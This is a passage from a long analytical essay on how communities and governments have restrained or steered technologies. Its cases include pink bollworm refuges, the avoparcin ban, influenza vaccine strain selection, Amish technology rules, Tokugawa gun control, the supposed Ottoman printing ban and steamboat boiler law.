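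From 2006 the EPA let Arizona's farmers stop planting refuges as part of an eradication programme that released large numbers of sterile pink bollworm moths. A resistant moth was likely to mate with a sterile one and leave no offspring, so the releases served the refuges' purpose of slowing the spread of resistance. The programme had begun in parts of Texas, New Mexico and northern Mexico in 2001. In 2018 the Department of Agriculture declared the pink bollworm eradicated from the cotton-growing areas of the continental United States.

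India had a stricter rule, but farmers did not comply with it. The government required refuges of at least 20 per cent when legal planting of Bt cotton began in 2002. Researchers first found resistance in bollworms collected in the state of Gujarat in 2008. Killing half of them took 42 to 47 times as much toxin as killing half of a susceptible group. *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China* reports that no major change in management followed, and that in 2009 bollworms were unusually abundant on Bt cotton in four of Gujarat's districts. By 2010 resistance had appeared in two neighbouring states.

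Indian farmers could also buy cotton with a second toxin, Cry2Ab, from 2006. By 2015 resistance to the two-toxin cotton was widespread too. Yet 94 per cent of India's cotton was still Bt cotton in 2019, perhaps because ordinary seed was hard to find and Bt cotton still worked against another major pest, the cotton bollworm.

China had no refuge rule. In the Yangtze valley, ordinary cotton made up about 13 per cent of the total from 2007 to 2009, and tests from 2008 to 2010 found a small rise in resistance. Farmers then took up a cheaper hybrid seed that grows into a random mixture of about three Bt plants to one ordinary plant. Between 2011 and 2015 the insects became susceptible again. Fabrick and colleagues call this benefit serendipitous, since the farmers apparently gained from lower seed costs and higher yields. The case is therefore good evidence that refuges work, but it doesn't show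 that an institution steered the outcome.

Genetics could instead explain the differences between countries. The pink bollworm probably originated in or near India and reached the United States and China only about a century ago, so the newer populations might have lacked the variation they needed to evolve resistance. Fabrick and colleagues compared resistant insects from Indian fields with strains bred for resistance in American and Chinese laboratories. Resistance involved the same two genes in all three countries. American and Chinese insects could therefore evolve resistance, though the comparison doesn't show that the resistant variants were equally common everywhere at the start.

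Arizona had a public farm advisory service as well as the refuge rule. *Genetically Engineered Crops* reports that cotton growers just across the border in Mexico had most of the same technologies but no equivalent service, and that they sprayed far more often. When an Arizona team ran a training campaign there, the growers cut their spraying by 31 to 40 per cent in 2012 alone. Such advice may also help explain why Arizona's farmers complied with the refuge rule. Sterile moths also contributed to the eradication. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* reports that they had kept the pest from establishing itself in California's San Joaquin Valley for more than 20 years from 1968, starting long before Bt cotton existed.

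A comparison within India avoids some of these problems. The cotton bollworm faced the same Bt cotton and neglected refuge rule as the pink bollworm, but had not evolved resistance that mattered to farmers. It eats many crops besides cotton, which may have served as refuges without being planted for that purpose.

### Antibiotics in chicken and pig feed

For decades farmers added antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth. In 1969 a British government committee recommended against this use for any antibiotic that doctors relied on, or that selected for resistance to one they did. Avoparcin was not a human medicine, but it is a close chemical relative of vancomycin, which in the 1990s was one of the few drugs left for some hospital infections. Bacteria that resist avoparcin also resist vancomycin. According to *Vancomycin drug resistance, an emerging threat to animal and public health*, Danish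 farms used more than 24,000 kilograms of avoparcin to promote growth, compared with 24 kilograms of vancomycin used to treat patients.

In 1993 researchers in Britain reported finding vancomycin-resistant *Enterococcus faecium* outside hospitals. This gut bacterium can cause serious infections. Denmark banned avoparcin in May 1995 and the European Union followed in 1997. Denmark also set up a programme to monitor antibiotic use and resistance in animals, food and people. *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program* (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007) reviews the programme's first 11 years.

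The ban worked well in chickens. By 2005, fewer than 3 per cent of the *E. faecium* samples from Danish broilers were resistant to vancomycin. *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* reports that vancomycin-resistant enterococci fell overall from 80 per cent to 2 per cent between 1995 and 2010. But fifteen years after the ban, a more sensitive test, which can detect resistant bacteria even when they are rare, still found them in 47 per cent of samples of broiler droppings. These results are compatible because resistant bacteria can be present in half the samples and still make up a tiny share of the bacteria in each.

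In pigs, resistance to vancomycin hardly changed for the first few years. Nearly all the resistant *E. faecium* in Danish pigs belonged to a single strain, in which the gene for vancomycin resistance sat on the same mobile piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to macrolides, another family of antibiotics. Pig farmers were still using tylosin, a macrolide. The bacteria that survived tylosin carried both genes, so its use maintained resistance to a drug that the pigs no longer received. Tylosin use fell sharply in 1998, and vancomycin resistance in pigs fell significantly in 1999 and 2000.

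Something similar may have happened in Norway, where vancomycin-resistant bacteria persisted in broilers for two decades after the avoparcin ban. The feed still contained narasin, a drug against parasites and a gut disease, and some evidence links vancomycin resistance to reduced susceptibility to narasin. The industry stopped using narasin in 2016, and resistance then dropped, as Simm, Slettemeås and colleagues report in *Significant reduction of vancomycin resistant E. faecium in the Norwegian broiler population* (2019). They describe the two events as coinciding, which is suitably cautious because the evidence comes from a single change in one country.

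A ban on one drug also left farmers free to use others. Denmark's total use of growth promoters kept rising until 1998, three years after the avoparcin ban. That year the government banned virginiamycin, another growth promoter, and producers voluntarily stopped giving growth promoters to broilers and to pigs in the last stage of fattening. The European Union ended their use altogether in 2006, 37 years after the British committee's advice. Tylosin's withdrawal also directly reduced macrolide resistance in *Campylobacter coli*, a cause of food poisoning. Resistance in Danish pigs fell from 66 per cent in 1998 to 20 per cent in 2005, but then stayed between 10 and 20 per cent.

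None of these studies had a control group of farms that kept using the drugs. The European Union's medicines and food-safety agencies warn in their *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion* that vaccination, the cleaning of buildings and a herd's earlier exposure to antibiotics all complicate estimates of how withdrawing the drugs affected animal health. The case that withdrawal reduced resistance rests mainly on timing. Resistance fell at different times in chickens and pigs, in each species after the drugs that favoured it were withdrawn. A general improvement in farm hygiene would not easily explain that pattern.

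The benefit to people is harder to establish. From 2002 researchers screened 485 healthy Danes and found only five vancomycin-resistant enterococci, but they had no comparable figure from before the ban. Antibiotic use in Danish hospitals rose by 39 per cent between 1997 and 2004, and calls in reports for doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics had no visible effect on the total. By contrast, a legal restriction on fluoroquinolones in livestock cut their use from 114 kilograms in 2001 to 18 in 2005. Denmark requires a prescription for veterinary drugs, which gave the government a way to control their use.

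### Choosing influenza strains twice a year

Influenza viruses change so quickly that a vaccine may be a poor match within a year or two. The World Health Organization brings experts together twice a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. They review data from a worldwide network of laboratories and recommend strains for the next season's vaccines (WHO, 2026). Manufacturers then need several months to produce the doses.

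The schedule saves time on decisions, because nobody has to argue each year about whether to act, but the vaccine still takes time to produce. In June 2025, after the experts had chosen strains for the northern winter of 2025–26, American scientists identified a new form of the H3N2 virus called subclade K. *Interim Estimates of 2025–26 Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Maloney, Reeves and colleagues, 2026) reports that subclade K differed from the H3N2 virus in the vaccine and made up 93 per cent of the H3N2 samples that American laboratories characterised that season. The experts added a subclade K virus to the northern vaccine in February 2026, but that vaccine would be used more than a year after the subclade was identified. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reports that in September the experts kept the same H3N2 strain for the southern winter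 of 2027.

Researchers estimate vaccine effectiveness by comparing patients who have influenza with patients who have similar symptoms but test negative for it. In one large American network in 2025–26, 26 per cent of adult outpatients with influenza had received the vaccine, compared with 35 per cent of those without it. The odds of vaccination were 0.35 among patients with influenza and 0.54 among the others, or about 35 per cent lower in the influenza group. After adjustment for age and other differences, the estimated effectiveness was 34 per cent.

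The CDC, the American public-health agency, has published estimates of flu vaccine effectiveness for most seasons since 2004. Since 2009 they have ranged from 19 per cent in 2014–15 to 60 per cent in 2010–11. The latest two, both preliminary, are 56 per cent for 2024–25 and 36 per cent for 2025–26. These two come from a different and much larger network of clinics and hospitals than the earlier ones, so they don't show that 2024–25 was one of the best seasons on record. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness against outpatient acute respiratory illness with laboratory-confirmed influenza* gives 33 per cent for 2024–25, and the long-running outpatient network's estimate for 2025–26 was 24 per cent. Effectiveness fell between the two seasons on either set of estimates, by 20 percentage points or by about 9.

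Elsewhere, the influenza vaccine worked about as well as usual against a virus it did not match. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports effectiveness against influenza A in Europe of 25 to 45 per cent across all ages and 47 to 72 per cent in children. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K* reports 23.5 per cent effectiveness in Beijing.

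Laboratory tests had suggested the vaccine would perform worse. Scientists usually judge a new strain by whether antibodies from ferrets recognise it, but a laboratory ferret has typically been exposed to influenza only once, while an adult has been exposed many times. Gavi's *What happened to the feared ‘subclade K’ flu strain?* describes a study of blood from 243 people, most of whom already had antibodies that recognised subclade K. The vaccine boosted these antibodies further. A vaccine's effectiveness in a given season therefore depends on people's past infections as well as on how well experts chose the strains, so it is a poor measure of the experts' skill.

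### Acting on selection instead of chasing the target

In India, toxins were the only real defence against the pink bollworm, and each had to keep working as the insects evolved. Arizona's refuges didn't depend on anyone noticing a new form of resistance. The rule stayed much the same for a decade, but it affected every generation of moths because resistant moths from Bt fields kept mating with susceptible ones from the refuges. The avoparcin ban also kept working without further decisions, since resistance no longer helped bacteria in chickens that ate no avoparcin. As in Sharp and Foster's model of hosts and their microbes, a small disadvantage compounds over many generations, so the slower party can benefit from how quickly its target reproduces.

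A refuge also avoids the control-theory limit on delay, because it doesn't respond to the amount of resistance. If the refuge is large enough to make resistance a disadvantage, resistance declines from the first season, and the time taken to reach the next decision matters much less.

Choosing influenza strains for vaccines succeeds in a different way. Experts try to keep up with the virus and sometimes fail, but a bad season doesn't end the programme because the next meeting is already scheduled. Even a partial match is useful. Maloney and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccination prevented 12,000 deaths in the United States in 2024–25. Strictly speaking, this is adaptation rather than steering, because the programme aims to protect people from the virus without trying to change how it evolves.

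Rules that act on selection have to stay in force. Resistant bacteria were still present in Danish broilers 15 years after the avoparcin ban, though in much smaller numbers. If farmers used the drug again, those bacteria would regain their advantage, and resistance would probably come back much faster than it first arose.

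## Communities that refused, delayed or limited a technology

Members of an Amish church agree on the technology rules they live by, whereas farmers had to follow rules on cotton refuges and animal feed that governments wrote. The Amish are a Christian group, most of them in the United States, who dress plainly and travel by horse and buggy. They use some modern technology, though outsiders often assume they reject all of it. WFDD's *Amish Community Not Anti-Technology, Just More Thoughtful* describes an Amish man in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, whose shop has a propane-powered forklift, hydraulic saws and cordless drills, and who checks his voicemail about four times a day.

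Historians have found serious problems with two older stories of restraint that writers on technology often cite. In one, Japan gave up guns, and in the other, the Ottoman Empire banned printing.

### How an Amish district decides

Among the Amish, the local church district usually makes decisions about technology, as Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. A district has about sixteen to twenty households and is led by a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Twice a year, before communion, members review their Ordnung, the district's agreed rules, which include limits on owning and using technology. The bishop can affect how fast the rules change but cannot decide for the church.

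Amish people often try a device before their church rules on it. Some Amish families in Lancaster County had telephones at home in the early twentieth century. Their churches ruled against home telephones around 1910, partly because of gossip on the shared lines, but from the 1930s they let several families share a telephone outside the home so that someone could call a doctor. The Amish can also watch their non-Amish neighbours, who have usually had a new device for years. This gets around the Collingridge dilemma, because a church district can learn what a technology does before depending on it, while other people take the risk.

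Wetmore (2007) writes in *Amish Technology* that the Amish require every technology they use to reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, not just to avoid harm. A fast car, for example, conflicts with the humility and equality they value because it is a way of showing off.

Rules on owning a technology are often stricter than rules on using it. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* quotes the sociologist Donald Kraybill explaining that the Amish ban on owning cars is meant to keep travel local and the community close-knit. Amish people may still accept a lift or hire a driver, but they have to arrange each trip and usually pay for it, so they are less likely to travel to a distant town on a whim. CSPO's *We're becoming a bit more Amish* adds that a ride with a neighbour can strengthen the tie between them. The rules can also differ by place. Nolt describes how a church might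 forbid a woodworker to use power tools in his home workshop but let a builder use them on an outsider's house.

Most Amish churches forbid connecting a home to the electricity grid. This rule keeps out televisions, computers and many devices that nobody had invented when churches adopted it. Batteries are acceptable for some purposes, but an inverter, which converts battery power to household current, weakens the rule. Peaceful Societies, summarising Wetmore's article, notes that the same current could power a television. A district that allows inverters therefore has to judge appliances one by one.

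Amish businesses have found many ways around the grid rule. MIT Technology Review describes mechanics who run tools on compressed air and hydraulic pressure, powered by stationary diesel engines. For *Amish Workarounds*, Ems interviewed business owners in northern Indiana who used complicated arrangements of this kind to stay competitive without breaking shared religious rules. Such workarounds can preserve the rule's purpose rather than evade it, because a saw that runs on compressed air cannot show television programmes. Church leaders also limit the size of firms, usually to ten or fewer employees, and may make an owner sell a business that outgrows the limit.

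The history of an Amish church at Grantsville, Maryland, suggests that church rules had a lasting effect on which technologies members used. The church split in 1895, partly over the telephone and partly over who should make such decisions. The two sides began with much the same way of life. Decades later, a family on the more permissive side had a radio and a telephone in the kitchen, but no television, while an Old Order Amish family nearby had none of the three. This comparison covers only two families, and people who disliked telephones would have tended to choose the stricter church.

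### What the Amish system depends on

A district is small enough for everyone to know who has bought what. Its members share a faith, and as adults they promised at baptism to follow the church's rules. The church may exclude a member who refuses to give up a forbidden device, and friends and relatives may avoid that person. Anyone who dislikes the rules can decline baptism or join a more permissive church, so those who stay tend to agree with the rules. A national government, by contrast, governs people who never chose its rules and cannot easily leave.

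The Amish also rely on a surrounding society that does not share their restraint. Outside factories make their cordless drills and the LED lights on their buggies, and outside hospitals treat them when they are seriously ill. They are pacifists, so other Americans defend the country. Their choices are still real, but a whole country that copied them would need its own hospitals, suppliers and army.

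An Amish district decides which technologies its members use and on what terms. That is a much smaller task than steering an industry, which may be why twenty households can manage it. The Amish have not changed the car itself, and American carmakers could ignore them.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

Japanese armies used firearms heavily in the sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that after 1637 Japan abandoned them for more than 200 years and went back to the sword. The Tokugawa family governed the country as shoguns, or military rulers, for most of that time. Readers who feared nuclear war had reason to like the story of a country that had given up a terrible weapon.

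Japanese historians have rejected the claim that Japan gave up guns, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. One source of the claim is a 1588 decree in which the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered farmers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and firearms. The decree's second article mentioned only swords, and officials enforced the decree mainly against people who carried them, because swords marked a warrior's rank. Villagers kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. In the main parts of Kumamoto domain, a territory governed by a lord under the shogun, a survey found 1,630 guns among villagers in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns rose to 586 by 1836.

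In Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had only 200. Lords did not always keep villagers disarmed, even after a rebellion. After an uprising in 1637–38, a lord confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639.

The Japanese restrained the use of guns against people. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in a village whose members used guns, bows or spears in a quarrel over land or water. Lords and farmers also seem to have had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Rebellious farmers fired guns as signals, and the lords knew that if they shot at their own people, those people might no longer accept their right to rule.

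Much of the daily control was local. The lord nominally owned a villager's gun, but the village decided who could have it. One village refused to renew a man's permission because it thought him selfish, and gave the gun to someone it trusted more. Villagers sealed another gun that was no longer in use. Neighbours could withdraw a licence, a control point like those the Amish have, but here the lord kept the register and the shogun's soldiers backed the system.

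Perrin was right about some things. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) estimates that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation during the period, but also describes limits on making them. From 1607 the shogunate allowed production only at an authorised centre, and it later paid the gunsmiths there whether or not they made guns, so that they would not need to sell illegally. Gunsmiths in Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but 500 or fewer a year by about 1700. Officials who inspected 1,040 guns in Matsumoto confiscated 500 and left most of the rest for scaring or hunting animals. The flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, reached Japan by 1643 but never spread.

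It is hard to tell how much of this was steering. Demand for new guns would have fallen in a long peace even without rules, and farmers had little reason to pay for a better weapon against boar. But the shogunate had helped create that peace, partly by settling disputes that people had once fought over. The licences and the restraint on violence are better evidence of control than the slow improvement of the guns.

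Japan's strict modern gun law grew out of a disarmament programme after the Second World War, not from an old tradition of doing without guns. The Allied occupation ordered the government to disarm civilians, and by March 1946 officials had collected almost 400,000 rifles and another 384,000 hunting rifles.

### The Ottoman ban that may never have existed

Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Germany by the 1450s, but the Ottoman government did not license a press to print Turkish, then written in Arabic script, until 1727. In the usual account, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic script in 1485, his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and the penalty was death. The delay of well over two centuries looks like a striking case of a state holding back a technology.

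In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) argue that Ottoman rulers accepted technologies that raised their income and resisted those that threatened it. This would explain the delay in printing without assuming that the Ottomans disliked new things. The same sultans adopted firearms within decades, and by the middle of the sixteenth century most of their elite infantry, the Janissaries, carried them. Religious scholars taught people that the sultan had a right to rule and to tax, and they owed much of their influence to teaching in person. Cheap books could have weakened the scholars and made taxes harder to collect.

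In their model, the ruler's revenue is

*R = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)*

Here *S₀* is what the economy produces beyond its basic needs, and *β₀* sets the share that the ruler can collect. The ruler chooses *θ*, the extent to which people may use the new technology, from 1 (no use) up to the most productive level. More use always makes the economy richer. It also raises the ruler's share if *γ* is positive and lowers it if *γ* is negative. The table assumes that full use would double the surplus, so *θ* can go up to 2.

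| *γ* | Revenue with full use, compared with none | The ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 34% higher | Allow it freely |
| −0.7 | 1% lower | Allow it up to *θ* = 1.43, for 6% more revenue |
| −1.2 | 40% lower | Suppress it |

Setting the slope of *R* to zero gives *θ* = −1/*γ*, which produces the middle row. A ruler can therefore gain by suppressing a technology that would double the country's wealth. According to Coşgel and colleagues, European kings had come to depend less on the Church before printing arrived, so *γ* was closer to zero. They attribute the 1727 licence to a similar change in the Ottoman Empire, where religious scholars had lost respect through corruption and local notables had become more important to the sultan.

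The model shows that suppression could have been rational, but not that it happened. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traced the story of the ban back through centuries of citations. Blair (2023) summarises the findings in a contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz. Schwartz could confirm only two of four supposed decrees against printing, and neither was a ban. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire, and the other was the 1727 licence. André Thevet, a French traveller who knew no Arabic, made the earliest claim of a ban in a 1584 book but gave no evidence for it. A century later Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among the Janissaries as a prisoner and spoke their language, denied that any ban existed.

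The missing decree doesn't settle whether the Ottomans restricted printing. Coşgel and colleagues, who also doubt that it was authentic, report an objection from 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. If that is right, a decree from 1485 would not be there even if a sultan had issued one. They infer a restriction from other evidence. Jews had a press in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, but neither group printed in Arabic script, and the 1727 licence included a promise that printing would "not again be hidden".

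The Ottomans may simply have preferred manuscripts. *The Order and Disorder of Communication* (Shafir, 2024) describes a society that knew about print but chose to circulate nearly all its writing by hand. Religious feeling may also have contributed. The sixteenth-century Habsburg ambassador Busbecq reported that the Ottomans thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed (letter quoted in Pearse, 2009, *Printing banned by Islam?*). Some texts were printed in Arabic script before the licence. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) presents block-printed tax receipts from the 1690s, which the government or forgers may have produced.

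After printing was licensed in 1727, Istanbul's presses published only 33 books in the rest of the century. This supports the view that demand was weak, since output should have risen sharply if a ban had been holding back strong demand. The evidence is not conclusive, because the government still chose who could print and excluded religious books, probably the most popular kind, until 1802. Output grew quickly only in the nineteenth century, when six new presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831. By then the state was itself a major publisher.

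The religious scholars' role is also less clear than the model suggests. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they checked the first licensed press's books for errors, revived the press after its founder died, and later ran it. This is good evidence that they did not oppose print in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but it doesn't show what their predecessors thought in 1485.

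### Do prohibitions last?

In *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog The Technium, the American writer Kevin Kelly reported his search for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past thousand years. He found about 40, counting only official bans by a nation, a culture or a religious group. A few lasted for centuries, such as Ming China's ban on ocean-going exploration ships, but most did not outlast the normal life of a technology, and later bans tended to be shorter. He concluded that prohibitions only postpone technologies.

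Kelly's list includes a century-long ban on guns in Japan, so at least one of his 40 cases is doubtful. A larger problem is that his chart shows only bans that had ended. Suppose that in every century half of all bans last 10 years and half last 200. A chart drawn in 2006 would include both kinds among bans that began before 1806, averaging 105 years. Among later bans it would include only the 10-year ones, because the others would still be in force. Bans would seem to have become much shorter even though their actual lengths hadn't changed. Kelly's claim that bans are getting shorter depends on the chart, but his general point that they are rare and hard to enforce doesn't.

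A ban's length is also a poor measure of what it achieves. Kelly says it is much harder to judge whether bans worked while they were in force. A ban could last two centuries and still fail because everyone ignored it, while ten years could be enough if people used the time to develop something safer.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of ethical objections, risks to other people, or similar concerns about harm that would not directly affect them. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then study the promising ones. This method can show that such restraint is possible and what helped it, but not how often people give in, because the project leaves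 out cases in which they did.

American nuclear power shows how much the choice of cases matters. No nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened in the United States until 2023. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses the example to argue that heavy regulation can halt one industry for decades while the rest of society keeps advancing. Kelly's method would miss this case because the country never officially banned nuclear power. High construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed to the halt.

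Most of the cases in this section would fall outside AI Impacts' definition. The Amish restrict technology to protect their communities, the shoguns wanted to protect their power, and the sultans, if they restricted printing at all, may have been protecting their revenue. Restraint for one's own benefit is probably easier to sustain than restraint for the sake of strangers, so even a well-documented success in these cases is little evidence that people can sustain restraint for strangers. Neither collection can be used to estimate what share of attempts succeed, because of how the cases were selected. This problem affects historical comparisons in general.

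### How outside competition ends restraint

A country loses little by holding back a technology while no rival benefits from it. After the uprising of 1637–38, Japan had no serious civil or foreign war for more than two centuries, and old matchlocks were good enough for tasks such as scaring boars. Europeans and Americans meanwhile kept fighting and improving their weapons. Even slow improvement adds up, since a rival that improves by 3 per cent a year is 2.4 times better after 30 years and about 370 times better after 200. An isolated country may not notice the gap until the rival arrives.

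In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry sailed American warships into the bay near the shogun's capital to demand that Japan open its ports. According to the Nippon Foundation, the lords of the domains then hurried to improve their firearms. Galindo García explains that the shogunate had to let them because it could not afford to rearm the country alone. Some of those lords soon became strong enough to overthrow the shogunate.

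The Amish have faced milder competition. CSPO reports that their carpentry shops could not compete with more industrialised ones, and that if the shops had closed, members would have had to work for outsiders, away from the community. Churches therefore began to allow powered hand tools. They could do so slowly and choose tools that suited them, because losing a contract is far less urgent than facing a foreign fleet.

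Competition between jurisdictions can also make a control point useless. By 1480 more than 110 presses were operating across western Europe. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there by only about 20 years. Printers whom one ruler drove out could set up shop under another. Coşgel and colleagues argue that this rivalry made suppression harder in Europe than in the Ottoman Empire, where a single government controlled a large territory. A town that refuses a data centre today has a similar problem if the next county will accept it.

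Rivals put more pressure on states to adopt some technologies than others. Ottoman sultans had to fight armies with guns, and they adopted guns quickly. Printed books posed no such military threat, and whatever the Ottomans lost by having few of them was much harder to see. Rival states can relieve the pressure by agreeing to hold back together, but each must be able to tell whether the others are complying.

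## National safety law for steam boilers, cars and leaded petrol

Competition between jurisdictions also weakened early safety rules for American steamboats. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but a boat going from New Orleans to Pittsburgh passed through ten states, and a federal court refused to let Louisiana apply its rules to one such boat. Only Congress could make rules for the whole river system, and it took decades to make rules that worked. Effective national laws on cars and leaded petrol also took decades.

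| | Steamboat boilers | Cars | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American deaths | 1816 | 1899 | 1923 |
| First credible warning | 1817 | 1942 (about car design) | 1922 |
| First law | 1826 (Alabama), 1838 (national) | 1901 (Connecticut speed limit) | 1924 (local bans) |
| First effective national law | 1852 | 1966 | 1973 |
| Measured result | Deaths per mile travelled fell by about three quarters | Deaths per mile driven fell by 39 per cent in ten years, for disputed reasons | Lead in young children's blood fell by about 95 per cent, partly for other reasons |

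### Steamboat boilers

In 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed several of the crew. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts that Philadelphia's city council asked a panel for advice the following year. The panel recommended testing boilers and fitting each with two safety valves, which release steam before the pressure becomes dangerous. It also recommended locking one of the valves to prevent tampering. The state legislature ignored the proposals, but Congress adopted very similar ones 35 years later.

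Engineers did not yet know why boilers exploded. Some believed that water inside them broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to investigate. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that even a slow rise in pressure could burst one. Congress had their report on explosions in 1836 but passed no law until 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people.

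The 1838 act required boiler inspections every six months but set no standard for passing them. The U.S. Congress barred anyone with a stake in making steam engines from serving as an inspector. But boat owners paid the inspectors' five-dollar fees and could look for a lenient inspector at any port along the route. The act also allowed crew members to be charged with manslaughter if their negligence killed someone. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in ten years and won nine, and the government later cancelled all or part of the penalty in six of those nine.

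In 1852 Congress replaced this system for passenger boats. Inspectors now received a salary and tested each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. A board of nine supervising inspectors could add rules as problems came up, and it soon banned life preservers filled with cork dust. Congress also made licensing a strong control point by denying a licence to any passenger steamer that did not meet the act's requirements.

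The board reported that deaths on the western rivers fell from 1,571 in the five years before the act to 315 in the five years after. But the earlier figure came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If newspapers had exaggerated as much before 1852, deaths actually fell by a factor of about two and a half rather than five.

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) used shipping directories to correct the record of explosions and combined the corrected record with estimates of how far people travelled. The table is calculated from their yearly figures for western rivers.

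| Period | Distance travelled per year (million person-miles) | Deaths from explosions per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 90 | 18 | 196 |
| 1848–52 | 1,699 | 180 | 106 |
| 1853–60 | 2,594 | 72 | 28 |

Travel was getting safer long before the 1852 act, but it was growing so fast that deaths still rose tenfold. Langlois and colleagues emphasise the falling risk per mile, and object to the historian John Burke's older account of a failing, unregulated industry. Passengers and newspapers saw deaths rising, so the public demand for a law was reasonable too.

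The 1838 act had no detectable effect on steamboat explosions, but the 1852 act probably reduced them. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and found that the explosion rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 and 42 per cent below it in 1860. On the earlier trend, the rate would not have fallen to its 1853 level until about 1864, so the act seems to have brought the improvement forward by about a decade. Some of the drop may have been due to a new pump that kept boilers supplied with water while a boat was docked. The pump came into wide use just before the act, and there were only 47 explosions in the eight years after the act, too few to separate the two causes with confidence.

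Inspection could also fail badly. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers released from prison camps. Voulgaris's *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard* recounts that the boat could legally carry 376 passengers and that its captain had refused to wait for full repairs to a damaged boiler. Some estimates put the deaths at 1,800. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single head and extended their authority to freight boats and tugs, which the 1852 act had exempted.

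### Factory boilers, insurers and engineers

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers in factories, and for decades insurers did much of the inspecting there. The first American boiler insurer, the Hartford company, opened in 1866, eleven years after steam users in Manchester founded an inspection association. Fitch explains in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. Between 1906 and 1915 they found nearly 1.7 million defects, of which just over a tenth were dangerous. Insurers had to pay if a boiler they had passed exploded, so they had a reason to be strict that the fee-paid inspectors of 1838 lacked.

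But insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought insurance. The Hartford company counted 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, with 259 deaths, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. It counted 365 explosions in 1897, though much of the increase may reflect the growing number of boilers. Britain also relied heavily on private inspection. *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980) describes many deaths, government inquiries and frequent demands for action. Even so, Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901.

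On 20 March 1905, an old boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The chief engineer had distrusted it and used it only as a reserve. The building collapsed and burned, killing 58 people. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, it took two more years of legislative work to create a state Board of Boiler Rules. Different rules in every state would have made it hard for manufacturers to sell across the country. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began work on a common code, which it published in 1915.

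The code ran to 114 small pages, and states could adopt it as law. Engineers could then revise it without each legislature having to learn about rivets and steel. But legislatures still had to adopt it, and some took a very long time. South Carolina passed its first boiler law in 2005, on the twentieth attempt in 30 years, after an explosion that March killed a boiler operator.

ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding, but it wrote the code, so its praise is weak evidence. Railway locomotives provide a more independent test of inspection. Congress introduced federal inspection in 1911, and Aldrich (2007), in *Running Out of Steam*, finds that it sharply reduced defects through the 1920s, though at high cost. Safety stopped improving after 1932.

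### Cars and the second collision

In September 1899 an electric taxi struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a New York streetcar, and he became the first person known to have died in an American car accident. States soon began to regulate drivers with speed limits and licences, but they paid much less attention to the car itself.

In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, an engineer who had survived a plane crash, published a study of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are spread over enough of it and over enough time. In a car crash, people often die in a second collision, when they hit the steering column or the windscreen. If DeHaven was right, car designers could prevent many of these deaths without preventing the crash.

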